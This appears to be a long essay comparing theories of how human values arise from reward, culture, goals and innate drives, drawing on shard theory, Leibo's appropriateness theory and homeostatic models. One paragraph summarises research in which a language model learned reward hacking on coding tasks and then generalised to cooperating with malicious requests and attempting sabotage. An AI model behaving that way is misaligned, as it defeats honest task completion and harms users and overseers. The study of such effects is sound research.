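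Sotala suggests that the brain stores at least part of its value function as feeling, so that thinking of a friend's house is pleasant and thinking of a dentist's chair is not. If so, the feelings should change with the body's needs and spread from one situation to the situations that lead to it. Both happen. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it again. A person who fears snakes may turn down a trip to the zoo, then grow anxious about any occasion where someone might suggest one.

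Sotala admits that the definition is too vague to produce new predictions. He also concedes that it does not fully explain why people act against their higher-order desires, as when an addict takes a drug while wishing not to want it. This is awkward because he criticized the economists' definition for the same failure.

### From juice to a value

Pope and Turner define values as influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts, and call these influences shards. They assume that most of the cortex starts out without built-in knowledge, learns by predicting what it will sense next, and receives a simple reward signal from older parts of the brain. They also argue that genes cannot specify most values directly. Critics dispute this, citing evidence that values are partly heritable.

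The main example is a baby who likes juice. At first the baby moves more or less at random, and at some point juice from a pouch reaches its tongue. Circuits present from birth respond to the sugar with a reward signal. The brain then determines which of its recent activity to strengthen, a step called credit assignment. It strengthens whatever led the baby to grasp the pouch, so the baby is more likely to grasp a pouch the next time one is in front of it.

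Later the pouch is off to one side. If the baby happens to turn, it sees the pouch, grasps it and gets the juice. Credit assignment then strengthens turning as well. Over many episodes, the chain of learned actions extends backwards from the taste to turning, crawling and crying for a parent. The baby also learns how the world works, including that a pouch still exists when it is out of sight. Once the baby can picture a pouch in the kitchen, reward can strengthen plans for getting there. By then the child is looking for juice, a thing in its picture of the world, and does not need any concept of reward.

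Credit assignment can be very crude. Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, an overview by a member of the same research group, suggests that the brain might strengthen everything that was active in the 30 seconds before a reward but not just before that. This would also strengthen irrelevant twitches, but useful routines would build up because they, unlike the twitches, would reliably come before later rewards. Udell expects a young learner to end up valuing a wide range of things that tend to go with reward.

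The same process is supposed to produce social values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, gives the example of a person who finds a friend's smile rewarding. Credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. In the three-level vocabulary, the smile is a basic value and liking the friend's company is a contextual one, so the two theories agree up to this point.

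### From bargaining to principles

Pope and Turner describe shards as bidding for plans, meaning that an active shard makes some plans more likely and others less likely, to the extent that doing so led to reward in the past. The table shows invented numbers for how strongly each shard favours each plan when a small boy sees his friend's juice pouch. They are based on the assumption that the friendship shard is a quarter as strong when the friend is out of sight.

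| Plan | Juice | Friendship, friend watching | Total | Friendship, friend away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grab the pouch | +3 | −4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |
| Ask the friend for a sip | +1 | +1 | +2 | +0.25 | +1.25 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

He asks when his friend is watching and grabs when she isn't. He doesn't yet have a rule to break, and his values are the same in both situations.

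Older children and adults can foresee which of their shards a situation will activate, and can plan around it. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope gives the example of hiding biscuits from oneself. Someone with fixed likings for biscuits and fitness would weigh one against the other, and would gain nothing by putting the biscuits out of sight. Hiding them makes sense if the sight of a biscuit activates a desire that is otherwise dormant. Rigoli's account of temptation also depends on cues, but nothing in his network would lead Alexander to stay away from the palace. The biscuit example is less decisive than Pope suggests, because economists explain the same behaviour by supposing that people give too much weight to immediate pleasures and know that they do.

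Udell applies this foresight to changes in values. In one example, a student who dislikes her own egotism turns down the best law school that accepts her, though the money would serve her other goals. She expects that years of reward for egotistical behaviour would make her more egotistical, so she refuses while her other values still outweigh her egotism. Her refusal would be puzzling if she had a single fixed set of goals and treated the school only as a means to them.

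Udell explains moral principles as a kind of treaty between learned values, or shards. Suppose a woman has learned to be generous to her friends, fair to her colleagues and patient with her children. Each of these shards is active in its own setting, and a rule such as "treat people kindly" would satisfy all of them. Outside those settings, what she has learned doesn't determine what the rule should require. Udell thinks this resembles moral philosophy, in which people look for a principle that matches their intuitions about familiar cases and then disagree about strange ones. Pope adds that people may learn to like symmetry in their beliefs, which might lead someone who cares about people to extend the same concern to fish, as his vegan interviewer had done.

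This is the least developed part of the theory. A treaty that covers a whole life requires some estimate of which situations will come up and how often. Pope said in the interview that he used to expect shards to make every trade that would benefit them, but now thinks this would take far too much computation. Rigoli's model has a similar problem, since the brain must average over contexts to choose a rule. Udell's version is less demanding, because a rule only has to satisfy the shards in situations the person has already met, but he does not describe how the brain would find such a rule.

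Rewarding a language model for narrow conduct can have broad effects. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. It learned to cheat, and in other tests it also cooperated with malicious requests and attempted sabotage. When the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct largely disappeared. The broad effects of a narrow reward therefore depend on how the learner understands what it is doing. However, the model had already learned about cheating and sabotage from human writing, so the experiment doesn't show that reward alone can create an abstract value.

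### "Reward is not the optimization target"

Textbooks often describe a reinforcement learner as trying to get as much reward as possible. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that this confuses what reward does to a learner with what the learner ends up pursuing. A later note limits the essay to policy-gradient methods, which adjust a learner's tendencies to act without giving it a model of the world. A standard version of the rule is:

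Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the learner's adjustable numbers, and Δθ is the change to them after an action. R is the reward received, b is a baseline (often the reward expected), and α sets the size of the step. π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more probable. If a robot expects 4 for putting rubbish in a bin and gets 10, then R − b is 6, and the robot becomes more likely to do the same in similar situations. The reward is used only to change θ, and the robot chooses its next action using θ and what it sees.

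Turner gives the example of going out for pizza with friends. The first bite is rewarding, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see everyone". Few of these thoughts were about reward, so the person comes to care more about pizza and company, not about reward itself. If someone went in thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", that thought would be strengthened too, and Turner accepts that a person can come to pursue reward in this way.

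He then imagines that people train the rubbish-collecting robot by pressing a button, and that it later works out what the button does. It could press the button itself, but its training has strengthened thoughts about rubbish and none about buttons. It may also foresee that pressing the button would make it care about buttons and leave the rubbish, which gives it a reason not to press if it wants the rubbish gone.

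Training favours whichever learners get the most reward, but Turner argues that this need not produce learners that seek reward. Turner's comparison is with evolution, which favoured whatever spread an animal's genes, yet people do not spend their lives trying to spread their genes. Training also favours anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for seeking reward.

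Mathematical proofs also show that some learning algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. Turner points out that these proofs assume the learner explores enough to discover every source of reward. If they applied to people, anybody would end up crossing the world for cocaine once the drug's high value had raised the value of every step of the journey. People never explore that thoroughly, and many avoid trying cocaine because they can guess what would happen.

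### Refusing the electrode

An argument about direct brain stimulation has persuaded many readers that reward is not what people ultimately want. In the 1950s, James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send a current into certain parts of their own brains. If people ultimately wanted reward, they should be eager for the same treatment, which researchers call wireheading, but most say they would refuse it. People also tend to turn down the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give them a lifetime of wonderful experiences in a simulated world.

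Shard theorists can explain both why the rats kept pressing the lever and why people refuse the electrode. The rats could not foresee the lever's effect on them, as a person can, and the current reinforced their pressing once they received it. A father who loves his children expects that an electrode would leave him caring about the electrode, and he refuses it because he cares about his children now. Udell gives the same explanation for why most people never take heroin, although they know how rewarding it would be.

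People's avoidance of heroin is weak evidence that they care about anything other than reward. Heroin ruins lives, so someone who cared only about total reward over a lifetime would also have good reason to avoid it. A harmless electrode that stimulated the brain's reward system would be a better test, but the evidence there is mostly what people say about imaginary cases, and they may not believe that the device would be harmless.

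In a footnote, however, Turner considers a smaller choice, between pizza without the pleasure of eating it and the pleasure without the pizza. He thinks most people would take the pleasure unless they were really hungry, and concludes that people usually care somewhat about pleasure itself. But he doubts that pleasure and the brain's reward signal are the same thing. If they are different, refusing pleasure is not the same as refusing reward, and neither the electrode example nor the pizza example establishes what people want.

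In slides from 2026, the philosopher de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about what reward could be in humans. Reward has to be simple enough for an innate signal to deliver, but it should also be worth pursuing. Turner drops the second requirement. In his view, the sweetness of juice teaches a child to value juice, but the child need not value the sweetness itself. In Rigoli's model, basic values meet both requirements because they shape what a person learns and are also good in themselves.

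### When a value stops paying

The two theories differ most clearly over a value that no longer brings reward. Suppose a woman has learned that generosity is rewarded with probability 0.8 both at work and among friends. Her colleagues then stop noticing it. Rigoli expects her to remain generous in both places, because generosity has become an end for her. If she did reconsider, she would reconsider the rule as a whole, and its average reward has fallen to 0.4 if she spends equal time in each place. If "look after yourself" averages 0.5 and has the same prior, she should switch to it even among the friends who still appreciate her.

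Shard theory suggests that she would become less generous at work but stay as generous with friends. If her estimates follow the Rescorla-Wagner rule with a learning rate of 0.2, five unrewarded acts at work lower the estimate there from 0.8 to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2)⁵ ≈ 0.26, while the estimate for friends stays at 0.8. An experimenter could test this by rewarding the same behavior in several settings, stopping the reward in one, and watching whether the behavior changes in the others.

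The result would be harder to interpret than it sounds. Learning spreads between similar situations, so her generosity to friends might weaken a little too. The fading also depends on the learning rule. In the policy-gradient formula, if b is 0 and the reward falls to 0, then R − b is 0 and her behaviour does not change. It fades only if she compares what she gets with what she expected, as the dopamine recordings suggest the brain does. A woman who values her own generosity may also see what is happening and change jobs, as Udell's student avoided the law school. Since her generosity could fade, persist or lead her to leave, shard theorists need to say in advance which they expect.

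Sotala thinks that some values survive the loss of the reward that created them, while others lose their appeal. But he also describes values as part of a value function that the brain constantly updates, and he does not explain what would protect the surviving values from those updates.

### Do people who plan pursue reward after all?

Seth Herd, who spent years studying the brain's dopamine system, objects that Turner's argument fits simple learners better than people. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target*, he says a creature can repeat what has worked, predict the results of its actions and choose the best, or pick a future it wants and plan how to reach it. Turner's essay covers the first, but Herd says people do the other two when a decision matters. Someone who compares futures by how rewarding they expect them to be is pursuing reward, though Herd thinks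 people do this "badly".

Herd also explains refusals of the experience machine by expected reward. A woman who imagines entering it pictures her family's grief, which feels bad enough to outweigh all the pleasures she would have inside. She is adding up expected reward but gives too much weight to whatever comes vividly to mind. Herd therefore expects more rational people to pursue reward more consistently. Another participant replied that many highly intelligent people would give up reward for what they hold most dear, and that even if intelligence were weakly linked to pleasure-seeking, that would not make reward everyone's real aim. Herd says he knows of no research that directly tests whether people pursue reward.

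Another objection in the same discussion is that simple training can produce a learner that does track reward. Suppose a network has to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A basic network learns to pull left. If the experimenter stops the training and moves the reward to the right lever, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely, as Turner would expect. But a network that has a memory, can see its past rewards, and has trained on many such switches will change to the right lever after perhaps five failures, with no further training. The same kind of training has produced a habit in one network and something close to reward-seeking in the other. People resemble the second network in that they have memories and live in a world where the sources of reward keep changing.

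Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, had already argued that even a planner need not want reward itself. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he describes a planner who starts with no desires. A simple process edits her desires whenever a reward differs from what she expected. She plans to get what she desires, while the process responds only to rewards she has already received. Byrnes expects her desires to attach mainly to things like food and friendship, because she learned about those first. This is the blocking effect that Kamin found in rats. If a child already expects the reward from sweets, she will not come to desire the brain signals that she later learns sweets also cause.

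Byrnes still expects most people to have a weak desire for reward, which they weigh against other things, and that would fit their choice in the pizza case. His argument is also limited, though he does not spell this out, because blocking works only while the old predictions are accurate. A drug that delivers far more reward than expected produces a large prediction error, and desire for the drug can grow quickly.

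Pope answers the charge of simplicity differently. A shard's context can be a thought as well as a sight or a smell, so a person who notices that they are thinking rudely may steer away from it before saying anything. People also learn to judge their own thoughts, and those judgments can act as rewards. This lets shard theory account for reflection, but it also brings the theory closer to the three-level model. A learned standard of politeness that applies whenever someone thinks about other people functions much like an ultimate value. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how such standards form and whether one of them governs the rest.

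Udell says the theory does not explain well why people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, sometimes long after making them. A man may realise at forty that a joke he made at twenty was cruel, although everyone laughed and nothing bad came of it. A process that strengthens whatever was active in the last 30 seconds cannot act on what he was thinking twenty years earlier. Udell suggests that people may learn to choose which memories and thoughts to dwell on, and so train themselves, but he calls this idea underexplained.

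## The views that start from culture or from goals instead of reward

Rigoli and the shard theorists disagree about how rewards turn into values, but both start from reward. On cultural and goal-based accounts, a woman might give money to strangers without having learned to do so from praise. She might give because she grew up among people who admired generosity, or because she has set herself the goal of being generous.

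### Values learned like words

A child hears the word "fair" many times before she can define it. Adults use it when they divide a cake, settle a quarrel or complain about a referee. On one cultural account, she needs no reward to learn what it means. Her brain learns the meaning as it learns about most things, by trying to predict what she will see and hear next. Concepts that people use in similar ways end up close together, so "fair" is near "equal" and "honest" and far from "greedy".

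Reward comes in later, when some of these concepts acquire a good or bad feeling. Adults smile when she is fair and frown when she is greedy, and they often use "fair" and "good" together. The feeling then spreads to related concepts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that fairness has a value of 10 for her, and that the value of another concept is 10 multiplied by the strength of its association with fairness. A political cause with an association of 0.2 is worth 2. If everyone she trusts spends a year mentioning the cause and fairness together, the association might rise to 0.7 and the value to 7, although the cause has never benefited her. This would help to explain why people's opinions on logically separate political questions tend to be correlated, and why a slogan can work by repetition alone.

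On this account, culture also has more influence when basic needs are met. A starving person doesn't need to be told to want food. Someone who is fed, warm and safe still has to decide what to do with their life, but their body gives them few strong signals about it. They fall back on what a person in their position is supposed to do, such as study, marry or join a cause.

A reward theorist can accept most of this. A value function has to work on some description of the world, and that description can come from something other than reward. Temporal-difference learning also spreads value from one cue to another. The two accounts could be tested against each other, because temporal-difference learning requires the new cue to come before the valued one, while association by closeness should work in either order. Culture is still needed to explain the range of things a person can want. For example,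 praise can't make a child want a doctorate in a society that has never had universities.

The emphasis on language is harder to defend. People can value one meaning of a word and not another, as when someone is proud of being a critical thinker but not of being critical of her friends. Some people act on their values consistently without being able to state them. Defenders can reply that by "linguistic" they mean abstract concepts in general, which language shapes and passes on. That reply is reasonable, but accepting it means giving up the claim that words themselves are special.

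Such an account may also describe only part of a person. The part of the mind that talks about values also keeps track of rules and reputations, so it may follow social norms more closely than the whole person does. A man may sincerely say that he lives for his career, because everyone he knows says so, yet be happiest when he is fishing. An account built on the concepts he expresses would leave out much of what motivates him. It may also understate how many rewards a comfortable person gets. People still want to impress their friends when they are well fed, and that wish need not come from culture, even though culture largely determines what will impress them.

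### Doing what someone like oneself would do

A group led by Joel Leibo at Google DeepMind explains choice without reward. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models people as if they had a large language model in their brains, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The group asks readers to judge this account by its usefulness, not as a description of how humans really are. A shorter statement of the theory, *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026), gives the mechanism.

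A person notices the situation, recalls whatever memories bear on it, and predicts what they will do next. The prediction then becomes the action. In simplified notation:

a ~ p(· | o, m)

Here o is what the person observes, m is what they remember, and p is the trained network, which gives each possible action a probability. The action a is drawn from those probabilities, and no term stands for how good an action is.

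In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana on a table. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, so the likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she will probably eat the banana. If she remembers that eating apples is forbidden, she is even less likely to eat the apple. Bob's request matters only at this table, while the prohibition will come to mind wherever there are apples. This difference resembles the one between a contextual and an ultimate value, but Leibo and colleagues explain it by what Alice remembers and when, without any reward.

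They think people usually act by answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does here. They contrast this with listing the options, working out the consequences of each and taking the one with the highest expected value. People do that too, but the theory treats it as a custom that some communities teach and enforce. A manager may get into trouble for not producing a cost-benefit analysis, much as someone might for wearing the wrong clothes to a funeral.

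Skilled work offers some support. Leibo and colleagues cite Harris, Boyd and Wood's finding that expert Hadza bow makers did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design. Most explained their choices as the Hadza way or as what the elders had taught them. Yet the bows work well enough to supply most of the meat the Hadza eat. A craftsman can therefore make an effective tool without having worked out why it works, but hunting success may still have shaped the tradition.

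The theory also explains praise and blame differently. In reinforcement learning, a scolding is a punishment that lowers the value of what the child did. Leibo and colleagues treat it mainly as information, which reaches everyone who sees or hears about it. When a woman tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister never hears of it and so isn't punished, but the friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. Children pick up such expectations early. By the age of two or three they object when others break a rule, and by six some will give up something of their own to punish selfishness.

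Leibo and colleagues say that standard reinforcement learning struggles to explain how people learn norms by watching others. This is true of a learner that updates values only from its own rewards, but one that can plan has less difficulty. For example, a girl who sees another child scolded can infer that she would be scolded for doing the same thing. Reward may also explain taboos on harmless foods. These taboos seem to be better evidence for Leibo and colleagues because they bring no material benefit, but keeping one may still bring approval, which Rigoli counts as a basic reward.

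A fairer test would remove the chance of approval. Suppose Alice is alone in a foreign hotel with a harmless food that her community forbids, and she is certain that nobody will find out if she eats it. Leibo's theory suggests that she will refuse it, because that is what someone like her does. A planner who cared only about approval would eat it. But a person acting from habit would also refuse, at least for a while, and so would someone who had come to value the taboo for its own sake. Her refusal would therefore count against the idea that people keep rules only to win approval, but not against reward-based theories in general.

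Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect people, but argue that pattern completion explains those effects too. They also argue that their theory is simpler because it has one mechanism and needs no utility function. That claim is doubtful because the network p has absorbed a whole culture, so most of what needs explaining is already inside it. The theory is also hard to refute, since training p on different material could have made it complete almost any pattern.

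Incentives also affect animals that have no culture to absorb. As Sotala pointed out, rats that are short of salt start to want salty water. In Alice's case, the theory treats her hunger and her taste for apples as memories, and it can explain her eating only as what hungry people usually do. Leibo and colleagues start from adults who already know their culture, and they accept that they can say less about how children learn it. Reward-based theories are most informative about those early years. The two approaches may therefore conflict less than they seem to, unless a reward theorist insists that adults still choose by expected reward.

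### Choosing without stored values

Alice's choice raises a more general doubt about whether the brain needs to store values at all. The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv have argued that it may not. A traveller choosing a hotel might rule out every hotel over budget and then take the remaining one closest to the station. She would have made a sensible choice without giving any hotel an overall score. An economist could still invent scores that match her choices, but that would not show that her brain had used them.

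Reward can also shape behaviour without stored values. Under the simplest form of the policy-gradient rule that Turner discusses, a child praised for sharing her toys would share them more often without learning that sharing is worth 8 or 9.

The main evidence on the other side comes from recordings of single cells. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe work by Padoa-Schioppa and Assad, who found cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, that responded to the value of an offered drink regardless of its taste. We would expect such cells if the brain converted different goods into a common currency. But a cell's activity can vary with value without representing it, because animals also attend more closely to a better offer and prepare to act on it.

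A reward theorist can give up stored values more easily than reward itself. Rigoli would have more to change, since contextual values are in the middle of his hierarchy. Those values might turn out to be tendencies to approach certain things in certain places. Planning would still require something like evaluation, because a person who imagines two futures has to prefer one of them, even if only by comparing them point by point.

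### Reward as progress towards a set point

A program that learns to play a video game receives the score directly, and an engineer has decided what earns points. An animal receives no such score. The taste of an apple and the warmth of an embrace arrive through its senses like any other information, so something inside the animal must label them as good. Juechems and Summerfield, psychologists at Oxford, call this the reward paradox.

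The usual explanation of where reward comes from is that evolution built circuits that turn certain sensations into reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as food and rest. They doubt such circuits are enough to explain what people value, because a hamburger is worth less to someone nervous before an exam, and perhaps nothing to a committed vegetarian.

They develop an old idea that the psychologist Clark Hull made famous in the 1940s, using a mathematical version by Keramati and Gutkin. The brain keeps track of several internal quantities, such as water and food, and has a set point for each, meaning the level it aims for. With two needs and the ordinary formula for distance, the rule is:

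δ = √((w* − w)² + (f* − f)²)

R(t+1) = δ(t) − δ(t+1)

Here w and f are the current levels of water and food, w* and f* are their set points, and δ is the distance from the current levels to the set points. The reward R is the amount by which that distance has shrunk, so it is negative if the distance has grown.

Suppose a hiker comes home four units short of water and three units short of food. Her distance is √(16 + 9) = 5. Each glass of water or portion of food supplies one unit. The table gives the reward from the next glass and the next portion if she has only drunk water so far.

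| Glasses already drunk | Shortfall of water | Reward from next glass | Reward from next portion of food |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.16 | 1.00 |

She should start with water and turn to food after the second glass at the latest. Each glass is worth less than the one before because she also has another need. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. If she were only thirsty, each of the first four glasses would be worth exactly 1, which is why experimenters who give water to thirsty monkeys can treat the amount of water as the reward. The fifth glass contains the same water as the first, but drinking it would leave her worse off. If she plans, she can know this without trying it.

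The rewards for the first four glasses total 2, which is the drop in distance from 5 to 3. Any other route between those two points would bring the same total, so she cannot gain extra reward by making herself thirsty and then drinking again. A learner that received a fixed reward for every glass could gain extra reward this way.

Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people also form set points for abstract goals, such as financial stability, professional status or moral worth. For example, a schoolgirl cannot compare every possible future, so she decides to become a lawyer and then does whatever brings her closer to that goal. To get into law school she must pass her exams, which may mean staying in tonight. They also cite research on taxi drivers, who tended to go home once they had earned a certain amount, even on days when customers were plentiful. Someone maximising income would instead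 work longest on the busiest days.

In their own experiment, participants ran a virtual zoo and chose among offers of lions and elephants. Participants were paid for the number of whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Choices depended about equally on which offer was larger and which animal was scarcer. Activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracked how far a choice corrected the imbalance, and in another part it tracked how large the imbalance was. This fits the theory, but the pay rule rewarded balance, so someone who cared only about money would have chosen much the same way.

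An earlier gambling study provides stronger evidence. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex followed how much a participant had already won, even though the best gamble on each trial did not depend on that total. The brain seems to keep track of a person's current position even when the task does not require it. The theory also needs a target to compare that position with.

Hull's theory lost support partly because animals keep eating after experimenters put food directly into their stomachs, and drink saccharin water, which has no food value. Juechems and Summerfield accept that pleasure alone drives some behaviour. They also admit that a set point for wealth sounds odd, because getting richer does not always make people want less.

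Generosity is at least as hard to explain with a set point. If a woman has a set point for giving, then giving more after she reaches it should feel like moving away from her goal. Some people may feel that way, but "be generous" usually means to keep giving rather than to reach a certain level. "Do not lie" fits better, since a person can aim for zero lies and miss that target with each lie.

### What a single reward can and cannot represent

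Reinforcement learning can still describe behaviour that depends on set points. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, note that a fixed rule for combining needs, such as the distance formula, turns them all into a single number. Having many needs is therefore not a problem in itself. A reward theorist can treat the hiker's thirst as part of her situation and leave the rest of the theory unchanged.

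Hamidi and Deacon think the difficulty lies in limits. An animal dies if it gets too hot or too cold, so it may have to stay within a range instead of maximizing anything. They give the example of gathering food while keeping danger within a limit. Suppose a bird can get 2 units of food a day in a safe place, or 10 in a dangerous place where its daily risk of death is 2 in 1,000. If its average daily risk can't exceed 1 in 1,000, it does best by spending half its days in each place, for an average of 6 units a day.

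No single reward makes that mixture the best choice. If the reward is food minus a penalty for danger, the bird does best by going to the dangerous place every day when the penalty is small, and to the safe place every day when it is large. If the penalty is exactly 4 units per 1-in-1,000 risk, the dangerous place is worth 10 − 8 = 2, the same as the safe one. Every mixture is then worth 2 as well, so the bird has no reason to prefer an even split.

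This gap is real, but it may be small for moral rules. Someone with an absolute rule against lying has a limit of zero lies, and a large enough penalty for lying will usually produce the same behaviour. The problem arises for looser commitments, such as being mostly honest but allowing oneself an occasional white lie. Even then, a theorist could replace the single number with several rewards, one for each need, and still hold that people learn from reward.

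The origin of the set points is a more serious gap. Hamidi and Deacon observe that homeostatic theories rely on evolution to supply them. That is plausible for water, but evolution cannot have given anyone a set point for becoming a lawyer. Juechems and Summerfield say they do not know how people arrive at such goals. They suspect that the process is partly arbitrary, tied to a person's sense of who they are, and open to influence from friends and advertising. Their theory needs something like the cultural accounts to explain these goals.

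### Learning from an instructed goal

Other people can give someone a goal in a few seconds, and the goal can then work as a reward. *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* reports experiments on how well this works. University students saw six pictures, 12 times each, and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each picture. In some blocks, a correct answer earned "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In others, the feedback was one of two abstract images, and before every trial the computer showed the student which one was the goal. After the feedback, students pressed a separate key to "collect" a point or a goal image.

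They learned from the images, although nobody had paired these with money, food or praise, but they learned better from points, even when a whole block used only one goal image.

The first experiment, with 54 students in the analysis, varied the number of image pairs in a block from one to four. Students only needed to consider the pair on the screen, but they learned less well as the number of pairs increased. They recognised the goal images about equally well throughout. The researchers concluded that students were trying to keep all the goals in working memory, the small store of information a person can actively hold in mind, which left less room for learning the keys.

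More images might have caused more confusion, so a second experiment, with 51 students, kept the number the same. Each goal block used eight figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In some blocks one feature identified the goals, for example when all the filled figures were goals. In others, students had to use all three features. They learned the keys significantly better when the rule was simple. From the first set of goal blocks to the second, their accuracy on the keys rose from 53 to 66 per cent, where guessing would give 33, and the time they took to collect a reward fell from 422 to 316 milliseconds. Both changes were larger with the simple rule.

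The researchers' explanation is that people compress a set of goals into a short rule, such as "filled figures are good", and store it in long-term memory, where applying it takes little effort. Consistent with this, students tended to learn better in the type of block where they recognised goals faster. The researchers acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Students who were learning well may have expected success more often and so collected it faster.

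These results are compatible with reward-based learning. The instruction changes what counts as a reward, and the students then learn from prediction errors, though more slowly. A sceptic could also argue that the students wanted to do well or to please the experimenter, and that the goal images only told them whether they were succeeding. The experiments cannot exclude this.

In Rigoli's model, the brain chooses among rules by how much reward each would bring, but these results suggest that a rule's simplicity also matters. "Get a PhD" is much easier to check than "become a good scholar", and a person might settle on it partly for that reason. The researchers connect their findings to what philosophers call value capture, in which people drift towards simple measures at the expense of the richer values those measures stand for.

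### How to choose a goal

The experimenter gave the students their goals. People who choose their own goals seem to face a circular problem, because they can't use reward to choose a goal if reward is itself progress towards a goal. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) take this problem as a reason to rethink how goals relate to a person's picture of the world.

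In the theory of telic states, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. An experience is a sequence of things a person does and perceives, such as a walk to the park, and a distribution gives the probability of each such sequence. For any two distributions, the goal specifies whether one is better or they are equally good. Distributions that are equally good form a group called a telic state, from the Greek for "end". For someone who only wants to reach the park, six routes there belong to the same group. If she also wants coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that do not.

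The goal therefore determines which differences a person needs to notice. In standard reinforcement learning, the learner starts with a description of the world, and reward then marks parts of it as good. Amir and colleagues think the description and what counts as good arise together. They credit the idea to Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who held that people group different objects as cups because they can drink from all of them.

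Maximising reward is one possible goal in this framework, so the framework extends reinforcement learning and does not contradict it. One of its examples is a person with two levers who aims for a certain number of wins. If the left lever wins 80 per cent of the time and the right one 20 per cent, a person who wants to average five wins in ten pulls can pull each lever five times. Someone who wanted as many wins as possible would pull left every time and average eight.

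To escape the circle, Amir and colleagues propose judging a goal by whether a person with limited mental resources could use it. "Checkmate the king" is a poor guide at the start of a chess game because no one can see that far ahead, but "control the centre" divides up the possibilities in a way a player can act on. They express the limited resources as a limit on how much a person can change their way of acting in one step. If a state is out of reach, the person should adopt a goal that leads to an intermediate state on the way there.

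This is good advice about pursuing goals, but it does not settle which ones are worth having. Sorting pebbles by colour and being mildly rude to strangers are both manageable goals, but that does not make them worth pursuing. Similarly, the chess player has a reason to control the centre only because she already wants to win. A reward theorist would say that basic values fill this gap. Amir and colleagues have so far offered a theory and some predictions, but no new experiments. They predict, for example, that a learner of this kind would do better on tasks where reward comes only after a long sequence of steps.

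### Expected states in place of reward

Active inference, the theory that Pezzulo, Rigoli and Friston used in their dessert example, replaces reward with expectation. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense. When a prediction fails, the brain can change it, or the person can act to make it come true. In an example from Leibo and colleagues, a person hears an unexpected noise in a room. The brain predicts that turning the head will bring the source into view, and the head turns. Wanting something works in much the same way. A thirsty person's brain expects the body to have enough water, and drinking makes that expectation true.

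A reward theorist can translate much of active inference into terms of reward by treating better outcomes as more expected. A common way to do this is to make the expected probability of an outcome proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If two outcomes have rewards of 2 and 0, the first then has a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12, and a person who acts to fulfil their expectations will favour the first. This translation leaves out curiosity. Turning towards a noise may do nothing except reduce uncertainty. Active inference already includes that motive, but a reward theorist has to add it as a further reward.

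The theory could also connect set points with culture. Leibo and colleagues suggest that someone who has learned that people like them are quiet in libraries will be quiet to fulfil that expectation. A set point for water and a rule about libraries would then both be expectations that a person acts to make true.

But they differ in how they respond to evidence. A man lost in a desert has good reason to expect that he will stay thirsty. If his brain revised its expectation to match, he would stop looking for water. Some expectations must therefore stay fixed despite the evidence, and these function much like basic values. Cultural expectations cannot all be like that, because people learn them from evidence. A man who has broken his diet every night for a year has good reason to expect to break it tonight, but he may still want to keep it.

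## How much of human value is innate

Reward-based theories and active inference both assume that the bottom level of human value is innate, but theorists disagree about what it includes. If it includes little more than responses to sweetness, warmth and pain, children must learn from experience to care about other people at all. Their later generosity is much easier to explain if they are also born with a liking for approval.

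### From a few rewards to dozens of drives

Shard theorists propose the shortest list of innate rewards, with only a few crude ones such as sweetness. Even this list may include a social reward, since CHAI's example uses a friend's smile, though people could have learned to find smiles rewarding.

The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp looked for innate motives in the emotions that people share with other mammals. He and Lucy Biven described seven emotional systems, which depend mainly on regions beneath the cortex. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) uses these systems as a starting point for describing human values.

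| System | What it does |
|---|---|
| Seeking | Drives exploration, including the search for food and shelter |
| Rage | Directs an attack at a particular threat |
| Fear | Makes an animal freeze, and later perhaps flee |
| Lust | Leads to courtship and mating |
| Care | Produces tenderness towards offspring and other loved ones |
| Panic/grief | Makes separation painful, which drives animals towards company |
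| Play | Lets young animals bond and practise skills |

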